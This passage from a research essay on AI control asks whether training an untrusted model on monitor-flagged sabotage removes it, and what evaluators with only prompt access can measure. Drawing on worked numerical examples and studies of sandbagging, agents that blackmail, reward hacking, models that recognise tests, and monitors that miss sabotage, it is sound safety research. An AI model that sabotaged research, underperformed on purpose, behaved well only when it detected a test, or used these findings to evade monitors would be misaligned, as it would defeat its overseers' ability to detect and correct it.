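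The two models responded very differently when the researchers trained them on one task and tested them on another. Training Cedar on a single worked science answer raised its score on the security puzzles by 17 points and at noughts and crosses by 41, because Cedar had been holding back on almost every task. Training Oak on an example from a general reasoning test raised its score on that test by 7 points but did not change its score on the security puzzles. In a third treatment, the researchers trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, but performance did not recover. A developer could therefore have seen the trained measure improve while the hidden behaviour did not change.

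Oak is more worrying for a control protocol. If a model sabotages only one kind of research, training on confirmed cases from other kinds of work may not help at all, and the developer may not know which kind to train on.

A model can also improve in many situations but keep a narrow weakness. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, which also makes the model misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. They then trained copies of the fine-tuned model on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of ordinary, helpful conversation. To measure misbehaviour, they asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each.

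After 10,000 examples, misaligned answers had almost disappeared. When the researchers told the model to format its answer as Python code, the rate was 0.41 per cent, about ten times as high as without the instruction. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers even with the instruction. The factor of ten is imprecise, because 0.41 per cent of the 2,400 answers from three training runs is only about ten answers, and a tenth of that is one. But the researchers found the same pattern with other benign data and with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

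The gap was much larger when they mixed insecure code with benign conversation in a single round of training. With up to 90 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the plain questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. With the Python instruction, the rate was 22.3 per cent after training on 20 per cent insecure code and 25 per cent after training on 90 per cent. Anyone who asked only the plain questions would have missed almost all of the misaligned behaviour. Training data for deployed models usually mixes good and bad examples, so this variant is probably closer to practice than two separate rounds of training.

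These researchers planted the bad behaviour themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of misalignment that arose less artificially, from reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the grader to get a high score instead of doing the task) in the company's production training environments. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic found that the model remained misaligned in some contexts after later reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard kind of safety training that rewards answers people prefer. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) similarly reports that standard training of this sort made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions over several steps. A research assistant writes code and runs experiments in agentic tasks, so most low-stakes sabotage would happen there.

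Anthropic has seen a similar result in its regular work on Claude. Its May 2026 post *Teaching Claude why* describes tests in which a model acting as an agent may resort to harmful means such as blackmail. Training on prompts very similar to the test lowered the blackmail rate significantly, but it did not improve results on a separate automated assessment that the training had not targeted. In a companion article, Anthropic calls this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. A developer that trains on every case its monitor catches, and measures the result only with that monitor, would have no second assessment to show this difference.

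### Improvement that carries over to new situations

Training can change a model's behaviour in situations unlike the training examples. Anthropic found that training on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's written account of how the model should behave, improved alignment in tests that looked nothing like the documents. Fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably also helped. Demonstrations of the right behaviour were often not enough, and training Claude to explain why an action was better worked better. CalcSnippets (2026), a website that summarises Anthropic's post, reports that the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent with a large set of constitutional documents.

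Results for released models are consistent with this but cannot isolate the cause, because the models differ in many ways besides their safety training. *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of tests, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. A perfect score on a well-known test is also weak evidence by itself, since training on data similar to the test can produce one. Anthropic's better argument is that other behaviours in its automated assessment have also kept improving.

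A more systematic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods that would reduce ten faults. Ordinary training had left these faults in released models, and they include sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth), deception and reward hacking. The agents worked on open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights, and each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any test data.

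For each fault, the agents tried to improve three to five tests at once. The score on a single test was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

If a model gives safe answers 60 per cent of the time before training and 80 per cent afterwards, it has closed half of the gap to 100 per cent. The agents maximised the geometric mean of this figure over the tests, so a method that fixed the behaviour in only one setting gained nothing. For example, closing 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third gives a geometric mean of zero, whereas an ordinary average would give 60 per cent.

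The winning methods also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen, for all ten faults. The gains persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. In tests with Petri, a tool that conducts open-ended conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every fault, in conversations of one, three and five turns. When the agents optimised for only one test instead of several, the improvement did not generalise. The invented example with one caught case and 100 varied ones is consistent with this.

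These headline findings show less clearly how much of the bad behaviour disappeared. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23.3 and 29.4 per cent of the gap. For a simple test with a failure rate of 40 per cent, closing 29.4 per cent of the gap would reduce the rate to about 28 per cent, a real improvement that would still leave most of the behaviour in place. The reported methods were also the best of roughly 150 for each fault, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck. Of the 39 methods that a later check flagged as cheating, 26 were resubmissions of an unchanged model, whose score could rise by chance alone. The tests that were not used to choose the method, especially the Petri conversations, are therefore better evidence than the scores the agents optimised.

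Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a frontier model. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had already received some alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, of around 2,400 examples, brought the model to an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. The agent optimised the Petri score itself, so this result does not provide the independent check that the experiments on smaller models did.

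Researchers can already measure all ten faults with a test or an automated audit, and the method depends on this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that errors in research work that people find hard to judge could pass unnoticed and leave developers confident in a model they have failed to align. Subtle sabotage of research is hard to judge in the same way.

Training away one fault can also strengthen another. Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way when irrelevant details of a prompt change. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that it suppresses some kinds of implanted misalignment but can reinforce others. If the model's usual answer is bad, teaching it to answer consistently may make the bad answer more common. To guard against side effects like this, Chen and colleagues had the frontier-model agent address all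 ten faults together and rejected any dataset that made one of them significantly worse. A control protocol that measures only the kind of sabotage it trains against would miss an increase in other kinds.

### What later training does to the improvement

Developers usually keep teaching a model new skills after a safety problem looks solved, and the new data may weaken the earlier correction. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

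*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines extra training on alignment-related material before the usual fine-tuning. This training could improve a model under favourable conditions, but the benefit extended only inconsistently to behaviours the researchers had not demonstrated, and a small amount of conflicting data in later training could override what the model had learned. The main experiments used one fairly simple setting, and most results came from a single training run, so they do not show how often these problems would occur in a commercial model.

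*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that harmless supervised fine-tuning erased a behaviour installed by earlier training but left the model's other abilities intact, so ability tests would not have revealed the loss. This fragility helps developers when the installed behaviour is bad but harms them when it is good. When a planted fault disappears after safety training, researchers should therefore check whether unrelated training would have removed it just as well, as training to talk like a pirate did for most of the Llama models.

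Safety training can also affect which behaviours later reinforcement learning reinforces. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trained models in environments where they could gain reward by harmful means. In one environment, larger chat models with safety training rarely or never did this, while two models of similar size without safety training did it about as often as the smallest chat models. Safety training had made the harmful actions rare, so reinforcement learning had few of them to reinforce. In other environments the effect could be the opposite, so a developer cannot assume that one good round of safety training will protect every later round of training.

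### Tests that the model recognises

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published experiments on training models not to scheme (covertly pursue other goals while appearing to cooperate). *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) recounts that the models often referred to the evaluation in their written reasoning, and that misbehaviour reliably increased when the researchers intervened to remove this awareness. Some of the measured good behaviour therefore depended on the models recognising the test.

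To work out how much of an improvement comes from the model recognising tests, researchers need its rate of misbehaviour before and after training, both with and without that recognition. A rise in the trained model's rate when recognition is suppressed is not enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of tests before training and 0.5 per cent afterwards, and that suppressing recognition raises the trained model's rate fourfold, to 2 per cent. If the untrained model misbehaves in 12 per cent of tests under the same suppression, training has still removed most of the behaviour. If the trained model's rate instead rises to 11 per cent, nearly all of the apparent improvement came from recognising tests.

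Measuring whether a model recognises a test is difficult. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes how often a model mentions a test unprompted from how well it can tell test material from real use when asked directly. A model may be good at telling them apart but seldom mention tests, so its silence does not show that it failed to notice one. The case study adds that some recognition may be unavoidable, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives models in real use.

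Low-stakes sabotage would happen in everyday work, so a developer could build tests for it from records of real jobs instead of inventing a dramatic scenario. The tests would still have to match details such as file names, tools and session length. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues also rejected any training method that made the model more likely to recognise an evaluation. This helps avoid choosing a method that only appears to work because the model recognises the test, but only as far as their measure of recognition works.

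### Implanted and ordinary behaviour

A common objection to model organisms is that they do not resemble the models developers worry about. Researchers install a backdoor in a short, separate round of training, usually as a simple rule tied to an obvious trigger. A tendency that developed over a long period of ordinary training might be closely linked to the model's other abilities and much harder to change. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* concedes that removing misalignment from model organisms can be very easy. Taylor and colleagues warn that the performance of their password-controlled sandbagging models may be easier to restore than that of models that underperform for their own reasons.

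The artificiality can also mislead in the other direction. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging into their models directly, so the models did not need to reason about when to underperform. A model that had to work this out in writing might be easier to catch. The Llama replication showed that choices such as the optimiser can determine whether a planted behaviour survives at all. Nobody can estimate from such results how hard a real tendency would be to remove without knowing which of these choices resemble ordinary training.

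Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, suggest checking that the model shows the bad behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and still has natural reasoning and internal activity. They built models with demographic biases in medical reasoning and found that preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, kept the models closer to the originals than supervised fine-tuning did. These checks reduce one kind of artificiality, but a model that looks natural may still have acquired its fault in an unnatural way.

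The objection weakens some findings more than others. When a treatment removes a planted fault, it may have worked because the fault was weak, especially if pirate training would have removed it too. But when a model passes the standard tests and then misbehaves after a small change to the prompt, those tests can miss the behaviour, however it arose. Model organisms also let researchers check their results against a known truth. The password let Taylor and colleagues verify that a sandbagger had kept its ability, which they could not have done with an ordinary model that scored badly.

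Anthropic's work on Claude's ordinary behaviour supports the most important finding from the experiments with planted faults, that training on material similar to a test can improve the result on that test without improving behaviour elsewhere. Chen and colleagues show that broader training can do better on faults nobody planted. But sycophancy and similar faults are poor stand-ins for diffuse sabotage, because they appear often and researchers already know how to recognise them. Redwood Research proposes an intermediate experiment that would try to train away deeply ingrained behaviours structurally similar to scheming.

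Sabotage itself would be harder to study than any of these because it would be rare. A few hundred questions are enough to measure a common fault such as sycophancy. But if a model sabotages 0.2 per cent of its jobs, a test of 800 jobs will contain no sabotage about one time in five. When that happens, even a perfect grader could not use the test to tell the model from an honest one.

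## Why can inference-only access not show whether the training works?

The researchers who studied backdoors, sandbagging and sycophancy trained a model and then tested what had changed. An evaluator with inference-only access can run the tests but not the training. Prompting shows only how the model behaves now, while the value of a training-based defence depends on how the model will behave after an update. Two models can give the same answers to every possible prompt and still change differently under the same update, so the evaluator cannot tell them apart by prompting them.

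### Two pairs of models with the same outputs

The numbers in these two examples are invented. In the first, an untrusted model writes evaluation code (situation A), which the monitor can judge, and cleans data (situation B), which the monitor cannot judge. One version of the model has a single parameter θ, which the logistic function converts into the probability of sabotage in both situations. Another version has two parameters, θ_A for evaluation code and θ_B for data cleaning. All three parameters start at −1.39, so both versions sabotage 20 per cent of their jobs in each situation.

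The developer now trains each version on the monitor's scores for evaluation code until sabotage there falls to 2 per cent, which requires lowering θ or θ_A to −3.89. Sabotage in data cleaning also falls to 2 per cent in the version with the shared parameter, but it stays at 20 per cent in the other version because θ_B has no effect on the jobs in the training data. If the two kinds of work are equally common, the overall sabotage rate is 2 per cent in the first version and 11 per cent in the second.

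Before the training, an evaluator who ran a million jobs on either version would only get a more precise estimate of the same 20 per cent. Knowing the exact probability of every output, which some providers reveal in part, would not help either, because both versions assign the same probabilities.

The second example concerns training speed. Two models each output a × b × x, where x is the input and a and b are the weights. One has weights (2, 2) and the other has (4, 1), so both compute 4x. The developer trains both at x = 1 towards a target of 0, with half the squared output as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01. The gradient for a is the output times b, and the gradient for b is the output times a.

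| | Model with (2, 2) | Model with (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient for a | 8 | 4 |
| Gradient for b | 8 | 16 |
| Weights after one step | (1.92, 1.92) | (3.96, 0.84) |
| Output after one step | 3.69 | 3.33 |
| Steps until the output is below 1 | 37 | 9 |

If the output represented a tendency to sabotage, the first model would need about four times as much training as the second, and would do more harm in the meantime. The size of the first step depends on a² + b², which is 8 for one model and 17 for the other. When ab is 4, this sum is at least 8 and has no upper limit. With weights of (40, 0.1), the same step would overshoot the target, taking the output from 4 to about −60.

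If the optimiser is Adam instead, the first step moves each weight by about 0.01 whatever the size of its gradient, which takes the outputs to 3.960 and 3.950. The gap is much smaller, but the evaluator still can't tell from the original outputs which model would move further.

### The general form

Suppose the developer trains on a single piece of work, an output y for the input x, and let r be its reward minus the baseline. The policy-gradient update then moves the weights by η r ∇log π(y | x). For a small step, the log-probability of some other output y′ for another input x′ changes by approximately

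Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η r [∇log π(y′ | x′) · ∇log π(y | x)].

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. When the monitor penalises an act of sabotage y, the penalty also makes y′ less likely if the inner product is positive, has no effect on y′ if it is zero, and makes y′ more likely if it is negative.

Both examples are cases of this. With a shared parameter, the gradients for sabotage in A and in B are the same, so their inner product is positive. With separate parameters, one gradient is zero wherever the other is nonzero, so their inner product is zero. In the a × b example, a² + b² is the inner product of the output's gradient at x = 1 with itself.

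Machine-learning theorists call the collection of these inner products the empirical neural tangent kernel. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse too many harmless requests, uses an equation of this kind to work out how training on one prompt affects the answer to another. The equation is exact only for very small steps, because the gradients change as the weights change. Still, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the inner products stayed fairly stable throughout training in an image-classification example. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often behaved as the kernel theory predicts when the task was framed as filling in a missing word. Long reinforcement learning on a large model may depart much further from the approximation,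 which would make the result harder to predict.

A log-probability is computed at the model's current weights. The gradient describes how it would change if the weights were different, and an evaluator who can only send prompts never sees the model with different weights. The evaluator can estimate how the output responds to changes in the prompt, but that is a different quantity from the gradient. Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that sensitivity to the input depends only on the function the model computes, so two models with identical outputs share it. Sensitivity to the weights depends on how the weights represent that function.

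Kim shows that the a × b example occurs inside transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer computes how much each earlier word matters for the next one by multiplying two weight matrices, the query and key matrices. If someone multiplies one matrix by a number c and divides the other by c, every output stays the same, but one gradient shrinks by a factor of c and the other grows by c. More queries do not help because the outputs are identical, which Kim calls a failure of identifiability rather than of measurement precision. Some model compression methods rescale weights in a similar way.

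However, rescaling alone may not matter much in ordinary models. In eight public models that Kim examined, balancing such pairs of matrices took factors between 0.837 and 1.077. If the weights (2, 2) in the example were unbalanced by a factor of 0.837, the first training step would be only about 6 per cent larger. Real models also differ in ways that rescaling doesn't capture, including which behaviours depend on the same weights.

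### The same problem in language models

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) showed that two networks with identical outputs, differing only in how their weights are scaled, can compute very different functions after a single update. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues extend this to safety testing, proving that even unlimited queries cannot certify that a model will still behave well after one gradient step. Under mild mathematical conditions, this holds for any choice of forbidden outputs and any training data, including data unrelated to the forbidden behaviour.

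Their proof uses a matrix version of a × b. Part of a network computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. Insert any invertible matrix M and its inverse between them, and the new network computes

(W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)x = W₂W₁x.

M cancels out of the output but still affects the gradients. Bakman and colleagues show that someone who knows the update in advance can choose M so that one step changes the output for a given input to any value they like. Networks with more hidden units can conceal more such changes.

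They also built fragile versions of two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which passed the usual safety tests. Before any update, the fragile Llama model gave safe answers to 95.4 per cent of the harmful requests in one test, compared with 97.5 per cent for the original. After a single update on 32 ordinary examples of following instructions, the original still gave safe answers 97.3 per cent of the time, but the fragile version did so only 8.5 per cent of the time. When the update used mathematics problems instead, the fragile version still gave safe answers 92.3 per cent of the time, so the outcome also depends on the data.

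These models show that such fragility is possible, not that it is common. Bakman and colleagues made them fragile on purpose and don't claim that normal training produces anything so extreme. With a step size ten times smaller, they could not produce a model that both passed the tests and failed after the update. Unlike the networks in the proof, the fragile language models don't match the originals on every input, so a broad enough test might in principle tell them apart. But the red team in a control evaluation may be free to look for a starting model like these.

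Models can also respond differently to the same training without anyone planning it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish intermediate versions from training. Two versions each scored 3.5 per cent on a set of arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, the best run of one reached 8.5 per cent and the best run of the other 55 per cent. An evaluator could not have predicted this difference from the initial scores alone. But models with equal accuracy can still give different outputs, and a closer look at the wrong answers might have revealed which version was nearer to getting them right.

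In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo versions on the same stored answers with the same randomly assigned rewards. With answers the later version had written, it gained 13.7 percentage points on average over 16 runs, and the earlier version gained 2.9. Because the training data was identical, the difference had to come from the models. Their starting accuracies did differ here, at 13.5 and 2.5 per cent, so prompting would have shown that the models were not alike, but not how much each would gain from training.

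### Could results from similar models be enough?

A defender of prompt-only evaluation could accept all of this but reply that evaluators rarely need proof. Developers build large models in similar ways and train them on similar text. If models that behave alike also tend to respond alike to training, an evaluator could study a few models that it can train and predict how the closed one would respond. The mathematics does not rule this out, but testing whether it works requires comparison models that somebody has trained.

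The best evidence in favour comes from Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They fine-tuned five open models from different families on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in another, such as do-it-yourself advice. If p_in is the rate in the trained field and p_out the rate in the other, their results roughly follow

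Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The slope β describes how strongly a change in one field carries over to the other. For each pair of fields, a single line fitted all five models well. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line without changing the line itself.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether a line fitted to four models predicts the fifth, which is the important test for an evaluator. They measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe answers. OLMo-3 was a clear exception for one pair of fields, with a slope of 0.16 compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models.

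Suppose, as an invented example, that a behaviour starts at 20 per cent in both fields and that the same slopes apply when a developer trains it away. If training lowers the rate to 2 per cent in one field, the four ordinary models' slopes of 0.39 to 0.66 imply a rate of 5 to 9 per cent in the other. The exception's slope of 0.16 implies 15 per cent. An evaluator who had calibrated the line on the ordinary models would therefore expect about half the misbehaviour that remained in the exception, or less.

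The slope also depends on which weights the developer trains. For medical training and do-it-yourself advice, it was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the first three layers of the models and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. So an evaluator needs to know the developer's method, as well as p_in after training, which nobody can measure before the model is trained. The experiments also used supervised fine-tuning to add bad behaviour, whereas a control protocol tries to remove it, often by reinforcement learning.

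Forecasts made before training have so far predicted the direction of a change in behaviour better than its size. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted that fine-tuning on one dataset would raise the rate of a hidden behaviour in one model to 23.2 per cent, but the actual rate was 63.4 per cent. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) concludes that it can be feasible to forecast many alignment failures from the training data for supervised fine-tuning, but it did not test reinforcement learning.

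Models of similar size can respond very differently to the same reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Two proposed explanations are that Qwen had already seen the test problems and that training amplified useful habits it already had. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found only marginal gains from the same procedure even on a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Qwen's developers had further trained to follow instructions.

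An evaluator can therefore use similar models to predict how the target will respond to training, and can estimate the error of that prediction, if the target resembles those models in whatever determines the response. This is hard to check for an untrusted model. The developer worries that the model may have a hidden tendency that ordinary models lack, and ordinary models provide no information about how training would affect that tendency.

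### The wider case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue more generally that audits need more than query access. A language model has so many possible inputs that auditors must guess which ones matter, and they may miss rare failures. Auditors also can't examine the parts of a system separately, for instance to tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer that knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault. When auditors find a problem, query access offers little help with fixing it beyond supplying bad examples to train on, and that training may not address the cause.

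Most of these objections are that the evidence about the current model is incomplete, and better tests would weaken some of them. The argument from the two examples is narrower, but it would hold even if an evaluator could query every input and knew every output probability.

Casper and colleagues discuss fine-tuning mainly as a way to search for harmful abilities that a model still has beneath its safety training, or that a later user could bring back. They do not ask how an auditor would measure the benefit of a defence that works by training. The closest they come is to say that auditors can better judge a developer's attempt to fix a flaw if they have the fine-tuning data and both the old and the new weights. Their paper supports the claim that prompting misses important things, but it is not evidence about how well any particular training-based defence works.

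### What prompting can still measure

Inference-only access supplies real measurements for some of the terms in the total cost of a training-based defence.

| What the evaluator measures | What it fills in | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's accuracy on the real model's work | The share of sabotage missed before the first update, and the honest work wrongly flagged | The monitor's accuracy once training has changed the work |
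| The starting rate of visible failures | The share of jobs sabotaged before the first update | Sabotage that nobody recognises, and all later rates |
| Task quality | The starting point for useful work lost | How much quality the updates cost |
| The behaviour of a version the provider has already trained | Harm after training and useful work lost, for that update | Harm during that training, and the effect of any other update |

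To measure the monitor's accuracy, the evaluator needs work with known faults. It can instruct the model to hide a bug in some jobs, mix these with ordinary jobs, and count the ones the monitor flags. It should use the actual untrusted model, because another model's bugs may be easier for the monitor to spot. Even then, bugs the model inserts on instruction may differ from those it would insert on its own.

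The starting rate covers only failures that a reviewer can recognise. If 3,000 representative jobs contain none, the evaluator can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate of recognisable failures is below 0.1 per cent. That bound does not cover bugs that the reviewers took for honest mistakes or did not notice.

In the earlier invented deployment of 100,000 jobs, these measurements would show that the fixed defence misses 1,200 acts of sabotage, but not whether training would cut that total to 246, cut it only to 630, or even raise it. The total could rise if the model kept sabotaging 2 per cent of jobs and the share the monitor caught fell to 10 per cent. The monitor would then miss 1,440 acts in the last 80,000 jobs alone, more than the fixed defence misses in all 100,000.

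An evaluator can learn far more from prompting when the provider has already trained the model and offers snapshots from before and after. The evaluator can give both snapshots the same tests and directly measure how the model responded to that update. In the example with two kinds of work, a test on data cleaning after the training would distinguish the model that improved everywhere from the one that improved only on evaluation code. But the result applies only to that update. The fragile Llama model looked almost unharmed after training on mathematics problems, and an evaluator who saw only that version would have had no reason to expect the harm from training on 32 ordinary instructions.

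## What can be learned by selecting among the model's samples?

An evaluator who cannot train the untrusted model can still find out which of its current outputs score best with the monitor. The usual method is best-of-n selection, in which the evaluator gives the model the same task n times, runs the monitor on all n outputs and keeps the one with the best score. This needs only inference access. Under some conditions, it produces nearly the same results as reinforcement learning on the same scores, but it is a poor substitute for training when the monitor misses some of the sabotage.

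### The link to reinforcement learning

Suppose a developer maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, π₀. If training could give every output any probability, the best result would be

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where r is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. With β at 0.5, an output whose reward is 1 lower than another's gets a factor about 0.14 times as large.

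An evaluator can approximate this formula by drawing n outputs from the original model and picking one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). This is called soft best-of-n, and its distribution approaches π* as n grows. If n stays fixed and β approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-n, which always picks the highest-scoring output. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) cites earlier results that best-of-n is asymptotically equivalent to the optimum of KL-limited reinforcement learning under some assumptions, and that it performs comparably in practice. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), best-of-n also has the highest possible win rate against the original model for a given KL divergence.

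The usual bound on how far best-of-n moves from the original model is

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

In nats (using natural logarithms), the bound is 0.6 for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. When many outputs tie, the true divergence can level off well below the bound, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) illustrates. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that best-of-n can return only outputs that the original model produced. If the model does something once in a million jobs, an evaluator is unlikely ever to select it, but training could make it common.

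### Sabotage that the monitor misses

Return to the invented model that sabotages 20 per cent of its jobs, and suppose that the monitor now scores every output. It flags 70 per cent of sabotage and 10 per cent of honest work. Out of 100 outputs, an average of 14 are flagged sabotage, 6 are unflagged sabotage, 8 are flagged honest work and 72 are unflagged honest work. If the evaluator keeps only unflagged outputs, the sabotage rate is

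0.06 / (0.06 + 0.72) = 0.06 / 0.78 ≈ 7.7 per cent.

More samples do not lower this figure. With two outputs per job, the rate is 10.4 per cent, because the monitor flags both about 5 per cent of the time and the evaluator has to return one of them. With four outputs it is 7.8 per cent, and with more it hardly changes, because all unflagged outputs have the same score. The divergence also levels off, at 0.25 nats, although the general bound for n = 16 is 1.8. A monitor with graded scores could lower the rate further, but only if the sabotage it fails to flag still scores lower than honest work.

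In the two-action example, training on the same flags can push the sabotage rate towards zero, because one parameter controls both caught and missed sabotage. With every job checked and β at 0.12, that model would settle at a sabotage rate of 0.17 per cent, while the formula for π* gives 7.7 per cent, about 45 times as much. π* is still the better result by the developer's objective, because it produces almost no flags.

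A real model could end up anywhere between these results, or do worse than both. In a larger invented example, the model starts with 80 per cent honest work, 14 per cent sabotage that the monitor would flag and 6 per cent sabotage that it would miss. Training makes the flagged sabotage 100 times rarer relative to honest work. The effect on the missed sabotage depends on how much of that change, measured on a logarithmic scale, carries over to it.

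| Carry-over to missed sabotage | Missed sabotage relative to honest work | Total sabotage rate | Flagged sabotage, share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 times rarer | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| Half | 10 times rarer | 0.9% | 0.17% |
| None | Unchanged | 7.1% | 0.16% |
| Minus one quarter | About 3 times more common | 19% | 0.14% |

Without carry-over, the rate is 7.1 per cent instead of 7.7 because this model still does the honest work that gets false flags. The carry-over has the same sign as the inner product of gradients that determines how training on one output affects another. Best-of-n gives the evaluator no estimate of the carry-over. Unlike examples placed in a prompt, selection does not change which outputs the model produces, so catching one case has no effect on the next job.

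The 7.7 per cent figure is still a useful baseline, because a developer could deploy the filter as a fixed defence, redoing each job until the monitor raises no flag. This would take about 1.3 attempts per job on average. To judge whether a training-based defence is worthwhile, evaluators should therefore compare it with 7.7 per cent, not with the original 20.

### When a better score stops meaning better work

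Most monitors can give graded scores. When they do, a larger n selects increasingly extreme outputs. Past some point, the quality of the work may stop improving or get worse even as the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

In an invented example, the same 20 per cent model produces, once in every 1,000 outputs, a kind of sabotage that the monitor scores above everything else. These outputs are among the 6 per cent that the monitor misses. Best-of-5 reduces the total sabotage rate to about 8.1 per cent. The rate then rises to 9.0 per cent at n = 16, 16 per cent at n = 100 and 66 per cent at n = 1,000, because the evaluator becomes more likely to draw one of these outputs and select it. The average monitor score continues to improve as n increases.

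The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model, a language model trained to score answers, in place of human judgement and called its score the gold score. They then used its preferences to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, and optimised another language model against these, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning with PPO. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score roughly followed

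best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method (this β is not the penalty strength). In both cases the gold score rises and later falls. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then held in a test up to n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning diverged far more from the original model than best-of-n did for the same amount of optimisation. Best-of-n always searches near the original model, whereas each training step starts from the model that the last step produced. An evaluator therefore cannot convert the 1.8 nats of best-of-16 into a number of training steps. The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared gold scores at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.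 An untrusted model may be able to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to do this, and that the laws may break down for models that can.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a proxy can support given the amount of data behind it. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most about

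σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimisation cannot raise this limit. With pM at 150 that happens at about 5 nats, and reaching 10 nats takes a pM of about 22,000. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation, for best-of-n as well as for reweighting by exp(r/β).

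Besides a rise followed by a fall, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three other possible curves: true quality may improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline at first and improve later. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the rise and fall on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where ordinary best-of-n became less accurate once n was too large. Softer selection may help because it relies less on the single highest score. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot control, some soft settings raised the rate of safe task completion by 8 to 9 percentage points from 43.8 per cent, but very soft selection lost most of that gain.

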